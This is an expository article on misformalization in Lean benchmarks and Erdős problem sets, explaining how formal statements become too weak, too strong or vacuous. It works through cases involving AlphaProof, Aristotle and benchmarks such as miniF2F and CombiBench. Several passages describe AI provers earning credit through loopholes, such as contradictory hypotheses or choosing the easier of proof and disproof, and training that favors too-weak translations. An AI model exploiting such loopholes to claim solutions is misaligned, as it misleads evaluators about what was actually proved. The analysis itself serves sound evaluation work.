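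Simple programs can sometimes find a counterexample without a trained prover. The counterexample checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote for Lean tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists, and uses Lean's procedures for deciding statements by computation. In Isabelle, another proof assistant, Nitpick looks for finite counterexamples and Quickcheck tests random values. A statement may still be false if these programs find no counterexample, because the only counterexamples may be large or may involve objects that the programs can't enumerate.

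If the intended claim is a known theorem, a disproof of the formal statement shows that it is a misformalization. The statement must be too strong or incomparable with the intended claim, because a statement that is too weak would follow from that claim and so be true. The counterexample often suggests the correction, because it is a case that the author forgot to exclude.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, described in *Nature* how AlphaProof disproved a lemma and thereby exposed a faulty definition on which the lemma depended. The kernel could confirm only that the lemma was false as written, so someone still had to work out whether the fault was in the lemma or in a definition behind it. The disproof was more useful than a failed search, after which the natural response would have been to try harder to prove the lemma.

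AlphaProof can do this because its developers trained it to disprove statements as well as prove them. According to *DeepMind's latest*, a news article about the system, AlphaProof trained by proving and disproving the problems in its database. The automated translations of these problems were imperfect, but disproving a badly translated problem was useful training too. In AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message for each lemma it receives. The language model receives the disproofs and can replace a false lemma instead of continuing to work on it. Developers can also use disproof to clean datasets by removing any statement whose negation a prover proves.

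### When a disproof counts as a solution

So far, a disproof has been a reason to correct the statement. For an open question, however, a disproof may count as the answer. A too-strong statement is then unsafe, because it can be false even when the intended statement is true.

If *F* implies *I*, then "not *I*" implies "not *F*" by contraposition, so the negation of a too-strong statement is weaker than the negation of the intended claim. A prover may therefore be able to disprove *F* with a case that has nothing to do with *I*. The table shows what a proof or disproof of *F* establishes about *I*.

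| Relation of *F* to *I* | Proof of *F* | Disproof of *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | proves *I* | disproves *I* |
| Too strong | proves *I* | leaves *I* open |
| Too weak | leaves *I* open | disproves *I* |
| Incomparable | leaves *I* open | leaves *I* open |

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduces a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system solves a problem by proving or disproving its Lean version. Crediting disproofs is reasonable when nobody knows the answer, but it means that errors in either direction matter. A statement that is too weak can be too easy to prove, and one that is too strong can be too easy to disprove. A system that can choose between a proof and a disproof will tend to find whichever is easier.

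Erdős Problem 125 is a real example. Let *A* be the set of natural numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the corresponding set in base 4. The set *A* + *B* consists of every sum of an element of *A* and an element of *B*. The problem asks whether *A* + *B* has positive density, and it had been open since 1996.

"Density" can mean several things here. The natural density of a set is the limit, as *N* grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to *N* that belong to the set. If this fraction has no limit, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, which are the fraction's limits inferior and superior. For example, the numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 make up exactly 1/9 of the numbers up to 999 but about 5/9 of the numbers up to 1,999, and the fraction continues to swing between these values. This set has lower density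 1/9, upper density 5/9, and no natural density.

Positive natural density implies positive lower density, because the two are equal whenever the natural density exists. The converse is false, because the numbers whose first digit is 1 have positive lower density but no natural density. So if the intended question is about lower density, the claim that *A* + *B* has positive *natural* density is too strong. Its negation is too weak, because it holds whenever the limit that defines natural density doesn't exist, even if the lower density is positive.

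In this case the weaker negation is also much easier to prove. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest element of *A* below 243 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest element of *B* below 256 is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. A sum of two such elements is at most 121 + 85 = 206, and any other sum is at least 243. So *A* + *B* contains none of the numbers from 207 to 242.

Infinitely many pairs of powers 3ᵐ and 4ᵏ have a ratio as close to 1 as one likes. When both powers in such a pair are close to some number *X*, the same argument gives a gap from about 5*X*/6 to about *X*. If *A* + *B* had a positive natural density δ, then for large *X* about δ*X*/6 of its elements would lie in that gap. The gap contains none, so *A* + *B* doesn't have positive natural density.

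This argument does not settle the lower density, because a set can have gaps of this size and still contain at least a tenth of the numbers up to every large *N*. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system first resolved the problem with "density" read as natural density, after which the wording changed to "lower density". The system then resolved the new version by showing that the lower density is zero. The new proof also uses powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, but applies the idea inductively to show that *A* + *B* becomes increasingly thin at suitable scales. This was one of the harder of the nine problems, and the full system did much better on it than the simpler versions did.

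The Lean version of Problem 125 asks the prover to replace a placeholder with `True` or `False` and then prove that this answer is equivalent to the claim about density. The claim is one side of an "if and only if", so the effect of making it too strong depends on the answer. If the answer is `True`, the prover has to prove the claim, and a too-strong claim is safe. If the answer is `False`, the prover has to prove the negation, which a too-strong claim makes easier. The system succeeded, and people found the false result about natural density when they examined what it had proved. Without that examination, the result would have been counted as an accepted solution.

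A related ambiguity affected the first part of Problem 741, which asks whether a set *A* for which *A* + *A* has positive density can always be split into two parts, each with the same property. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system had found a proof using natural density before the intended meaning was settled as upper density. Positive natural density is the stricter condition, and using it makes both the hypothesis and the conclusion stricter. Neither version therefore implies the other, and neither a proof nor a disproof of the natural-density version would by itself have answered the intended question. The system again solved the corrected version.

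### Two errors that Aristotle found

In December 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev described on the Xena blog how he had combined ChatGPT with Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to formalize solutions to about ten Erdős problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that provers can find errors in existing formal statements. They mention a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480.

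Problem 56 concerns sets of numbers from 1 to *N* that don't contain *k* + 1 numbers of which no two have a common factor above 1. The multiples of the first *k* primes form such a set, because any *k* + 1 of them include two that share one of those primes as a factor. Erdős conjectured that no such set is larger. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian disproved this in 1994 with a counterexample for *k* = 212.

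The conjecture needs the condition that *N* is at least the *k*-th prime. Without it, the conjecture fails for *k* = 2 and *N* = 2. The set {1, 2} can't contain three coprime numbers because it has only two elements, but only one of them is a multiple of 2 or 3. This counterexample is unrelated to the one for *k* = 212, and Erdős would have learned nothing from it.

Comparing the prover's answer with the known answer would not reveal this error. The intended conjecture and the too-strong version are both false, so a disproof of either gives the expected answer. To find the error, someone has to check whether the counterexample uses a case that the conjecture was meant to exclude.

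A misplaced condition can also have the opposite effect, as in Problem 480. The question is whether, given an infinite sequence *x*₁, *x*₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1, infinitely many pairs *m*, *n* satisfy |*x*<sub>*m*+*n*</sub> − *x*<sub>*m*</sub>| ≤ 1/(√5 · *n*). Fan Chung and Ronald Graham proved that they do. The right-hand side makes sense only if *n* ≠ 0, but the formal statement required *m* ≠ 0 instead.

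If *n* = 0, the left-hand side is |*x*<sub>*m*</sub> − *x*<sub>*m*</sub>| = 0. Lean's library defines division by 0 to give 0, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true. Every positive *m* therefore forms a valid pair with *n* = 0, so any sequence has infinitely many valid pairs. Loosening the condition on the pairs makes a "there are infinitely many" claim easier to satisfy, just as it does for a "there is" claim. The formal statement was therefore too weak, and it could be proved without showing anything about how the terms of a sequence cluster. Aristotle solved Problem 124 in a formal version that was also weaker than Erdős intended.

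## How does a statement become too weak?

If the intended claim *I* is true, a too-weak formal statement *F* is also true, so the kernel correctly accepts a proof of *F*. The mistake is to treat that proof as evidence for the part of *I* that *F* leaves out, which may be false. Weakened statements range from those that are still hard to prove to those that leave almost nothing to prove.

### Leaving out part of the problem

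The miniF2F version of Problem 6 from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, the inequality about the sides of a triangle, leaves out the cases of equality. To see what this loses, write the sides as *a* = *y* + *z*, *b* = *z* + *x* and *c* = *x* + *y*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive. The expression in the problem then equals

2[*xy*(*y* − *z*)² + *yz*(*z* − *x*)² + *zx*(*x* − *y*)²].

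No term is negative, which proves the inequality. The sum is 0 only if *x* = *y* = *z*, so equality holds exactly for equilateral triangles.

This formula gives both parts of the answer. But a Lean prover can often prove a polynomial inequality by giving a few squares as hints to an automated command, which then searches for a suitable combination of them. Such a proof need not cover the equality case, and the benchmark still counts the problem as solved.

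Problem 6 from 1981 loses more when formalized. It defines a function on pairs of natural numbers by three rules: *f*(0, *y*) = *y* + 1, *f*(*x* + 1, 0) = *f*(*x*, 1) and *f*(*x* + 1, *y* + 1) = *f*(*x*, *f*(*x* + 1, *y*)). The task is to determine *f*(4, 1981). As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, the miniF2F version requires only a proof that *f*(4, *y* + 1) = 2^(*f*(4, *y*) + 3) − 3, which relates each value to the next without giving any of them. To solve the original problem, one must also work out that *f*(4, 0) = 13 and apply the relation 1,981 times. The answer is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, and a prover can get full credit without stating it.

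### Assuming the conclusion

Adding a hypothesis weakens a theorem, and the extreme case is to add the conclusion itself. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, give an example from an exercise about a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. If *S*ₙ is the sum of the first *n* terms, and 2*S*ₙ/*n* + *n* = 2*a*ₙ + 1 for every *n*, the exercise is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. Here is the faulty Lean version, with some variables renamed and a proof in place of the original `sorry`:

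```lean
theorem circular (a : ℕ → ℝ)
    (ha : ∃ d, ∀ k, a (k + 1) = a k + d)
    (h : ∀ m, 2 * (∑ i in Finset.range m, a i) / m + m = 2 * a m + 1) :
    ∃ d, ∀ k, a (k + 1) = a k + d := by
  exact ha
```

The hypothesis `ha` is identical to the conclusion, so the proof only has to cite it. The same defect is harder to spot in a longer theorem, because the extra hypothesis may restate the conclusion in a different form or assume the one lemma that makes the problem difficult.

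This theorem also has an off-by-one error. `Finset.range m` contains the numbers from 0 to *m* − 1, so the sum stops one term before *a*ₘ. For *m* = 1, the hypothesis `h` gives *a*₁ = *a*₀, and for *m* = 2 it gives *a*₂ = *a*₀ + 1/2. The first two differences are 0 and 1/2, so the sequence isn't arithmetic, and `h` contradicts `ha`. The theorem is provable as long as it includes `ha`, so a proof doesn't reveal the error in the sum. If a reviewer deleted `ha` without noticing that error, the theorem would become false, and a disproof could then reveal the error.

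Yu and colleagues train a model to translate problems into Lean. In the last stage of training, the model learns to prefer translations that a prover proved over those it failed to prove. A language model first checks each translation's meaning and rejects those that fail, but it will miss some errors. Among the faulty translations that pass, the training favors those that are too weak. It would strongly favor a circular theorem like this one if the theorem passed the check.

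### Hypotheses that contradict each other

A problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, C6, became vacuous in CombiBench through a single missing condition.

The problem concerns an infinite word *W* in the letters *a* and *b*. The word repeats, and its shortest period *N* is greater than 2ⁿ, where *n* is a positive integer. A finite, nonempty word *U* is "ubiquitous" if *Ua*, *Ub*, *aU* and *bU* all appear somewhere in *W*. The task is to prove that there are at least *n* ubiquitous words. The Lean version represents *W* as a function from the integers to a type with two elements and has these hypotheses:

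```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The line `hW` makes *N* a period of *W*, and `hW'` is supposed to make it the shortest by ruling out every smaller *N*′. In mathlib, a function *W* has period *c* if *W*(*z* + *c*) = *W*(*z*) for every *z*, so 0 is a period of every function. And *N*′ can be 0, because Lean's natural numbers include 0.

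A contradiction follows quickly. Since *N* is greater than 2ⁿ, it is positive, so 0 is one of the values below *N*. Setting *N*′ = 0 in `hW'` gives the claim that 0 is not a period of *W*. But 0 is a period of *W*. From this contradiction Lean lets a prover conclude anything, including that *W* has *n* ubiquitous words. The whole proof takes two lines:

```lean
have h0 : 0 < N := Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN
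exact (hW' 0 h0 (fun z => by simp)).elim
```

`fun z => by simp` proves that 0 is a period, and `.elim` derives the conclusion from the contradiction. The same two lines would prove any other conclusion from these hypotheses, including 0 = 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's longer proof that uses the same contradiction. Requiring 0 < *N*′ in `hW'` removes the contradiction, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem. As in the FormalMath problem about divisors, the missing condition belongs in a hypothesis, so omitting it weakens the theorem.

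Several of Lean's automated commands routinely check whether the hypotheses are inconsistent, and finish the proof if they are. A model that tries such a command early on many problems will sometimes solve a vacuous one without deliberately searching for a contradiction or identifying the problem as vacuous.

Ordinary notation can also become contradictory when it is formalized. One olympiad problem concerns positive numbers *a*₁ < *a*₂ < … < *a*ₙ and adds the convention *a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*₁, so that a formula involving neighboring terms wraps around. A human reader understands that the increasing order stops at *a*ₙ. The Lean version puts all *n* + 1 terms into one strictly increasing sequence and requires the last term to equal the first, which is impossible if the sequence has at least two terms. With only one term the hypotheses are consistent, so the theorem isn't strictly vacuous, but it is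 vacuous in every case of interest.

### Changing the setting

Replacing "for all complex numbers" with "for all real numbers" normally weakens a theorem, because real numbers are a special case. The effect is less simple in Problem 57 from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems.

The problem is whether two collections of functions on a finite abelian group *G* are the same. (A finite abelian group is a finite set with a well-behaved addition, such as the integers modulo 3.) Google DeepMind's *Ben Green's Open Problem 57*, a page of its collection of formalized conjectures, defines them as follows. Both start with three functions *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ of two variables in *G*, with absolute values of at most 1. For each *g* in *G*, φ(*g*) is the average of *f*₁(*x*₂, *x*₃) · *f*₂(*x*₁, *x*₃) · *f*₃(*x*₁, *x*₂) over all triples with *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = *g*. The collection Φ consists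 of weighted combinations of such functions φ, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The collection Φ′ is defined the same way, except that *f*₃ may depend only on the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂.

AlphaProof Nexus settled a version in which all the functions take real values. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that Green then told the researchers he had meant complex values.

The two collections differ for real values, as a small calculation shows. Let *G* be the integers modulo 3, and let each of the three functions be −1 if its two arguments are equal and 1 otherwise. Their product is 1 if *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are all different, and −1 if any two are equal. Let *h* be the function with *h*(0) = 1 and *h*(1) = *h*(2) = −1. Three elements of *G* add up to 0 exactly when they are all different or all equal, so the product agrees with *h*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) except at the three triples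 whose entries are all equal. Multiplying the two and summing over all 27 triples gives 24 − 3 = 21.

If *f*₃ depends only on *x*₁ + *x*₂, the total can't be more than 19. We only need to consider functions with values 1 and −1, because the total is linear in each value. Each choice of *x*₃ gives nine triples. Their contribution can be 9 for at most one choice of *x*₃ and is at most 5 for each of the other two, so the total is at most 9 + 5 + 5 = 19. Weighted combinations can't exceed this limit either, so the function φ from the first calculation is in Φ but not in Φ′.

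This argument fails for complex values. Functions in Φ′ can then also reach 21 by using cube roots of 1, so the comparison with *h* no longer shows that φ is outside Φ′. The real-valued result therefore did not settle the complex case, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system could not immediately settle it either. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, again on the integers modulo 3. The researchers formalized the claim that it works, and the system proved that claim, so the collections differ in the intended version too.

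The real-valued version is better described as incomparable with the other version than as too weak, because neither implies the other in any obvious way. Restricting the values to real numbers shrinks both collections, and two collections may differ before such a change and coincide afterwards, or the reverse. The two versions have the same answer, but that doesn't make the real-valued one faithful.

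### Giving away the answer

Lean checks proofs of propositions, but many competition problems ask for a number or a set. People who formalize these problems usually look up the answer and ask for a proof that it is correct. Even the fuller Lean version of the 1983 problem includes the condition for equality that contestants had to find.

How much this helps a prover depends on the problem. One miniF2F problem defines *a* ∗ *b* as *a*ᵇ + *b*ᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. A Lean version released by Harmonic drops the operation and asks for a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which Lean can confirm by arithmetic. Another problem asks for all positive integers *k* and *n* such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides *k*⁴ + *n*². The only solution is *k* = 2 and *n* = 4, where −32 divides 32. Its Lean version includes this solution in the statement (and has a separate error in how it handles the subtraction).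 A prover no longer has to find the pair but would still have to rule out all the others, which may well be harder.

Including the correct answer in a statement does not make it logically too weak. A complete written solution would prove exactly the same claim, that (2, 4) is the only solution. The task does become easier because the solver is given the answer, so a score on such problems measures only the ability to prove answers.

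A benchmark can instead leave a placeholder for the answer, as the Lean version of Erdős Problem 125 does on one side of its "if and only if". The prover is meant to write `True` or `False` there. But the placeholder can hold any proposition, including the claim about density itself, and then the theorem has this form:

```lean
theorem restated (P : Prop) : P ↔ P := Iff.rfl
```

A formal statement is too weak if it asks only for a proposition equivalent to the question being studied. Every proposition is equivalent to itself, so the question can be given as its own answer, and the proof is immediate but doesn't resolve the question. Requiring the answer to be a Boolean value, which is either true or false, doesn't help. With classical logic, Lean can convert any proposition *P* into the Boolean `decide P`, which is true if *P* holds and false if it doesn't, even when nobody knows whether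 *P* holds.

For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator can require the literal word `True` or `False`. For a number, the evaluator could require digits, but the answer to the 1981 problem involves a tower of 1,984 twos, which has far too many digits to write down, so it has to be given as an expression. A prover could then define a function by the three rules in the problem and give its value at (4, 1981) as the answer, which would be correct but would only restate the problem. Lean can't check whether an expression is informative, so someone has to decide which expressions count as answers. Experts reviewed each of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions to the Erdős problems, so they would presumably have noticed an answer that merely repeated the question.

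Placeholders are much safer when any value that makes the theorem true is a useful answer. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave their system a theorem about the speed of an optimization algorithm, with a placeholder for the schedule by which the algorithm adjusts its steps. The system found a schedule and proved that the algorithm reaches the desired speed with it. The system had no known answer to repeat, and any schedule that made the theorem true was good enough.

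### Forgetting a condition on what must exist

A claim that something exists becomes weaker if a condition on that thing is missing. ProofNet includes an exercise about groups with 312 elements. For a prime *p*, a Sylow *p*-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of *p*. The exercise is to prove that for some prime *p* that divides 312, the group has a Sylow *p*-subgroup that is normal, a kind of symmetry that most subgroups lack. The conclusion of the Lean version is:

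```lean
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

This statement requires neither that *p* is prime nor that it divides 312. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that *p* = 1 satisfies it. All powers of 1 are 1, so the subgroup contains only the identity, which makes it normal in any group. Restoring only the condition that *p* is prime would not repair the theorem, because *p* = 5 does not divide 312 and so also gives the trivial subgroup.

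The intended proof uses *p* = 13. By one of Sylow's theorems, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups divides 312/13 = 24 and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13. The only such number is 1, so the group has just one Sylow 13-subgroup, which is normal because it is the only one. A proof that chooses *p* = 1 uses neither this argument nor the number of elements in the group.

The condition missing from the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 was also missing from an earlier informal version. The problem concerns the same kind of numbers as Problem 125, those whose digits in some base *d* are all 0 or 1, which makes them sums of distinct powers of *d*. Take several different bases, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large integer be written as a sum of distinct powers of the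 first base, distinct powers of the second, and so on?

The difficulty depends on whether the powers may include *d*⁰ = 1. In 1996, Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li studied a version that excludes it, allowing only powers from *d*ᵏ upward for any fixed *k* ≥ 1. The bases must also have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. They proved the case of 3, 4 and 7 and conjectured the rest. Erdős later published the question without these restrictions.

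If 1 is allowed, there is a short proof. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base. Suppose the powers listed so far add up to *S*, and every integer from 0 to *S* is a sum of some of them. If the next power *u* is at most *S* + 1, adding *u* to these sums extends the range to *S* + *u* without a gap.

We still need to check that *u* is never larger than *S* + 1. For a base *d*, the powers listed so far are 1, *d*, …, *d*ᵐ⁻¹ for some *m*, which add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1). The power *d*ᵐ has not yet appeared, so it is at least *u*, and the sum for this base is at least (*u* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1 over all the bases, so *S* is at least *u* − 1. This proves the claim for every positive integer, not just the large ones.

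Without the 1s, this argument cannot start, because the smallest remaining powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16, and no sum of them equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. One would first have to find a long enough run of consecutive integers that can all be written as sums of the remaining powers.

Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle a Lean version that allowed the 1s, and Aristotle proved it on its own. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalog of Erdős problems, described the proof there as simple and credited it with answering only the easier version. The harder version stayed open. The easier version also covers bases with a common factor, which the harder one excludes. For all other choices of bases, the easier version follows from the harder one and is too weak.

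Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization that nobody detected until an AI found a trivial proof. But the Lean statement matched at least one reading of a version that Erdős himself had published, so a reviewer who compared the two line by line would have found nothing wrong. The clues were in the 1996 paper and in how easy the proof was for a problem that had been open for decades.

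## What do default values such as 1/0 = 0 do to a statement?

Mathematical formulas often carry unwritten conditions. A reader who sees "1/*x*" in a textbook assumes that *x* is not 0, because 1/0 is undefined. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, so a translator who copies the formula symbol by symbol loses the condition, and the formal statement covers a case that the intended claim excludes. The faulty version of Erdős Problem 480 could count pairs with *n* = 0 for this reason.

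### Why every function returns a value

In Lean, the type of division on the real numbers requires a real result for every pair, even when the divisor is 0, so whoever defines division has to choose a value for that case. Lean users call such an arbitrary choice a junk value. In Isabelle, as in Lean, 1/0 is 0. Manfred Kerber asked on the Isabelle mailing list why this was so, since he had expected the system to leave the value unspecified. The answer was that Isabelle's logic has only total functions, which have a value for every argument, so the definition of division has to be complete.

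Instead of using a default value, division in the proof assistant Agda takes an extra argument, a proof that the denominator is nonzero, according to a message that Mario (2015) answers in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. Logicians have also proposed a third truth value for formulas that contain undefined terms. Paulson (2021) objects in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that even *x* = *x* would then be true only where *x* is defined, and that mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

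These are the conventions in Lean and mathlib that matter most for translated problems:

| Expression | Usual value | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| remainder of 7 on division by 0 | undefined | 7 |
| 2 − 3 in the natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 3/2 in the natural numbers | 1.5 | 1 |
| √(−4) in the real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| log 0 | undefined | 0 |
| log(−2) in the real numbers | undefined | log 2 |
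| arcsin 2 in the real numbers | undefined | π/2 |

Mathlib defines log *x* as log |*x*| for negative *x*, and sets arcsin *x* to −π/2 for *x* below −1 and to π/2 for *x* above 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues incorrectly say that all of these values are 0. The difference can decide whether a statement is true. "Some negative number has logarithm 1" is true in mathlib, because log(−*e*) = 1, but it would be false if the logarithm of every negative number were 0.

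Subtraction and division of natural numbers differ slightly from 1/0, because 2 − 3 and 3/2 have values that aren't natural numbers. Lean cuts negative results off at 0 and rounds fractions down. The operation depends on the type of the numbers, which often isn't visible. `2 - 3` is −1 if the numerals are integers and 0 if they are natural numbers, and without other information Lean takes a numeral to be a natural number. A beginner on Lean's chat forum, rzeta0 (2024), in *further reading about why `a/0 = 0` and `a \in ℕ, a=4/3`*, at first thought this behavior was incorrect.

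### Where the extra case lands

In ordinary mathematics no real number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0. Lean nevertheless accepts both of these:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, 1 / x ≠ 0 := fun h => h 0 (by simp)
```

The first line proves that some *x* has 1/*x* = 0, by taking *x* = 0. The second uses the same *x* to disprove the claim that 1/*x* is never 0. Both translations dropped the condition *x* ≠ 0, which widened the domain. By the polarity rules, this weakened the "there is" claim, which became provable although the intended claim is false. It strengthened the "for all" claim, which became false although the intended claim is true.

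If 1/0 were left unspecified, as Kerber expected, Lean could prove neither 1/0 = 0 nor 1/0 ≠ 0. The prover could then no longer use the unwanted proof of the too-weak statement, but the too-strong statement would be harder to diagnose, because the prover could neither prove nor refute it.

A missing condition often does no harm. For example, one exercise is to find *f* given that *f*(*x*) + 2*f*(1/*x*) = 3*x* for every nonzero *x*. Replacing *x* by 1/*x* gives *f*(1/*x*) + 2*f*(*x*) = 3/*x*, and eliminating *f*(1/*x*) gives *f*(*x*) = 2/*x* − *x*. If a translator omits "nonzero" from both the hypothesis and the conclusion, the theorem is still true. At *x* = 0 the hypothesis becomes 3*f*(0) = 0, so *f*(0) = 0, and the formula also gives 2/0 − 0 = 0. The textbook argument still proves the theorem, because 1/(1/*x*) = *x* holds in Lean even at 0.

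Only some of the conditions in a problem may be necessary. A version of a 1962 olympiad problem asks for a proof that if √(√(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1)) > 1/2, then −1 ≤ *x* < 1 − √127/32. Harmonic's Lean translation, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce, adds three hypotheses that keep the numbers under the root signs from being negative. Two of them are unnecessary. If *x* > 3, or if the difference under the outer root is negative, the outer root is 0 in Lean, so the assumption that it is greater than 1/2 already excludes these cases.

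The remaining hypothesis, −1 ≤ *x*, is essential. At *x* = −2, Lean gives √(−1) = 0, so the left-hand side is √√5, or about 1.5, and the inequality holds although the conclusion fails. But this hypothesis is also half of the conclusion, so keeping the theorem true means assuming part of the answer. On paper, that part takes no work either, since it is only the condition for the square roots to exist.

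### A subtraction that loses two numbers

Problem 5164 in FormalMath concerns two sets. *M* contains the numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* the numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. The claim is that *M* is a proper subset of *N*. Since *b*² − 4*b* + 5 = (*b* − 2)² + 1, choosing *b* = *a* + 2 puts every element of *M* in *N*. The number 1 belongs to *N*, through *b* = 2, but not to *M*. The Lean version is:

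```lean
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5} := by
  sorry
```

Everything here is a natural number, so Lean replaces *b*² − 4*b* by 0 whenever it would be negative, and then adds 5.

| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value of *b*² − 4*b* + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
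| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The Lean version of *N* is missing 1 and 2. But *M* contains 2 (when *a* = 1), so 2 is a counterexample to the Lean theorem that *M* is a subset of *N*. This theorem is too strong because shrinking the set on the right makes an inclusion harder to satisfy.

In Lean, the true relation is the reverse. The truncated set is {5, 10, 17, …}, which is *M* without the number 2, so Lean would accept a proof that *N* is a proper subset of *M*. The original exercise asks for the relationship between the sets, so an evaluation that let a model choose the relationship and prove it would accept this wrong answer and reject the correct one.

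Writing the formula as `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` repairs it. The order of the terms makes no difference on paper, but in this order the subtraction never truncates, because *b*² + 5 exceeds 4*b* for every *b*. Using integers for *x*, *a* and *b* is more reliable, because nobody then has to check when a difference can be negative.

### A sum over no divisors

The FormalMath problem `algebra_56552`, in which the terms *a*<sub>*d*</sub> for the divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ, is vacuous because mathlib gives 0 no divisors. Every natural number divides 0, so the set ought to be infinite. Mathlib's `Nat.divisors`, however, returns a finite set. It collects the numbers from 1 to *n* that divide *n*, and for *n* = 0 there are no numbers in that range. One line turns the resulting contradiction into a proof of the theorem:

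```lean
exact absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The intended argument, which the one-line proof skips, counts strings of zeros and ones. A string is primitive if it isn't a shorter string repeated. Each of the 2ⁿ strings of length *n* is a primitive string written one or more times. So if *a*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of primitive strings of length *d*, these numbers satisfy the hypothesis, and no others do. Rotating a primitive string of length *n* produces *n* different primitive strings, so the primitive strings of length *n* fall into groups of *n*, and *n* divides *a*<sub>*n*</sub>.

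Whether the error makes the statement too weak or too strong depends on which default mathlib happens to use. If the set of divisors of 0 were defined as {0}, the hypothesis would require *a*₀ = 1, while the conclusion would require 0 to divide *a*₀, which means *a*₀ = 0. The theorem would be false, and a prover could refute it. It would also be false if "*n* > 0" were restored in the hypothesis but not in the conclusion, since nothing would then determine *a*₀.

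The same convention is convenient elsewhere. Euler's function φ(*d*) counts the numbers from 1 to *d* that have no common factor with *d* other than 1, and the values φ(*d*) over the divisors of *n* add up to *n*. Mathlib states this identity for every natural number, including 0, because it defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, which makes the sum 0.

### A rounded exponent

In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (10 January 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes an error from a collaborative Lean project on prime numbers. Tao writes that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had translated a lemma into Lean, and that he had not reviewed the translation carefully enough. It type-checked and looked right, but it used natural-number division in several places that called for real division, so *n*^(3/2) became *n*¹. A real base doesn't determine the type of the exponent,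 and Lean took the 3 and the 2 to be natural numbers.

The lemma belongs to a proof about *L*<sub>*n*</sub>, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to *n*. A number is highly abundant if its divisors have a larger sum than those of any smaller positive integer. The project set out to show that *L*<sub>*n*</sub> is not highly abundant once *n* reaches 89,693², or about 8 billion. The proof picks three primes *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ slightly above √*n* and three primes *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ slightly below *n*. It then replaces the factor *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃ of *L*<sub>*n*</sub> by a slightly smaller multiple of 4*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, which produces a smaller number with at least as large a divisor sum. The project's written plan, Prime Number Theorem And ...'s *Tertiary explicit estimates*, states the lemma as

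1 − 4*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃/(*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃) ≥ 1 − 4(1 + 1/log³√*n*)¹²/*n*^(3/2).

With *n* in place of *n*^(3/2), the right-hand side subtracts more, about 90,000 times as much at *n* = 89,693². This lowers the bound, so the faulty inequality follows from the intended one, and the exponent error made the lemma too weak. Tao doesn't identify the other places, but the lemma contains only one other quotient of whole numbers, 4*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃/(*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃), which is less than 1. If Lean rounded that down to 0 as well, the left-hand side became 1 and the inequality was trivial.

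The messages in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao, 2026) show that Tao had opened a task for the lemma by 22:08 on 9 January. Alex Kontorovich, another mathematician on the project, claimed it at 22:19 and reported at 22:38 that AlphaProof had solved it. Tao had approved the result by 23:01. A contributor then noticed that the lemma was misformalized, and by the following evening Tao had approved a corrected statement, removed the proof and opened a new task.

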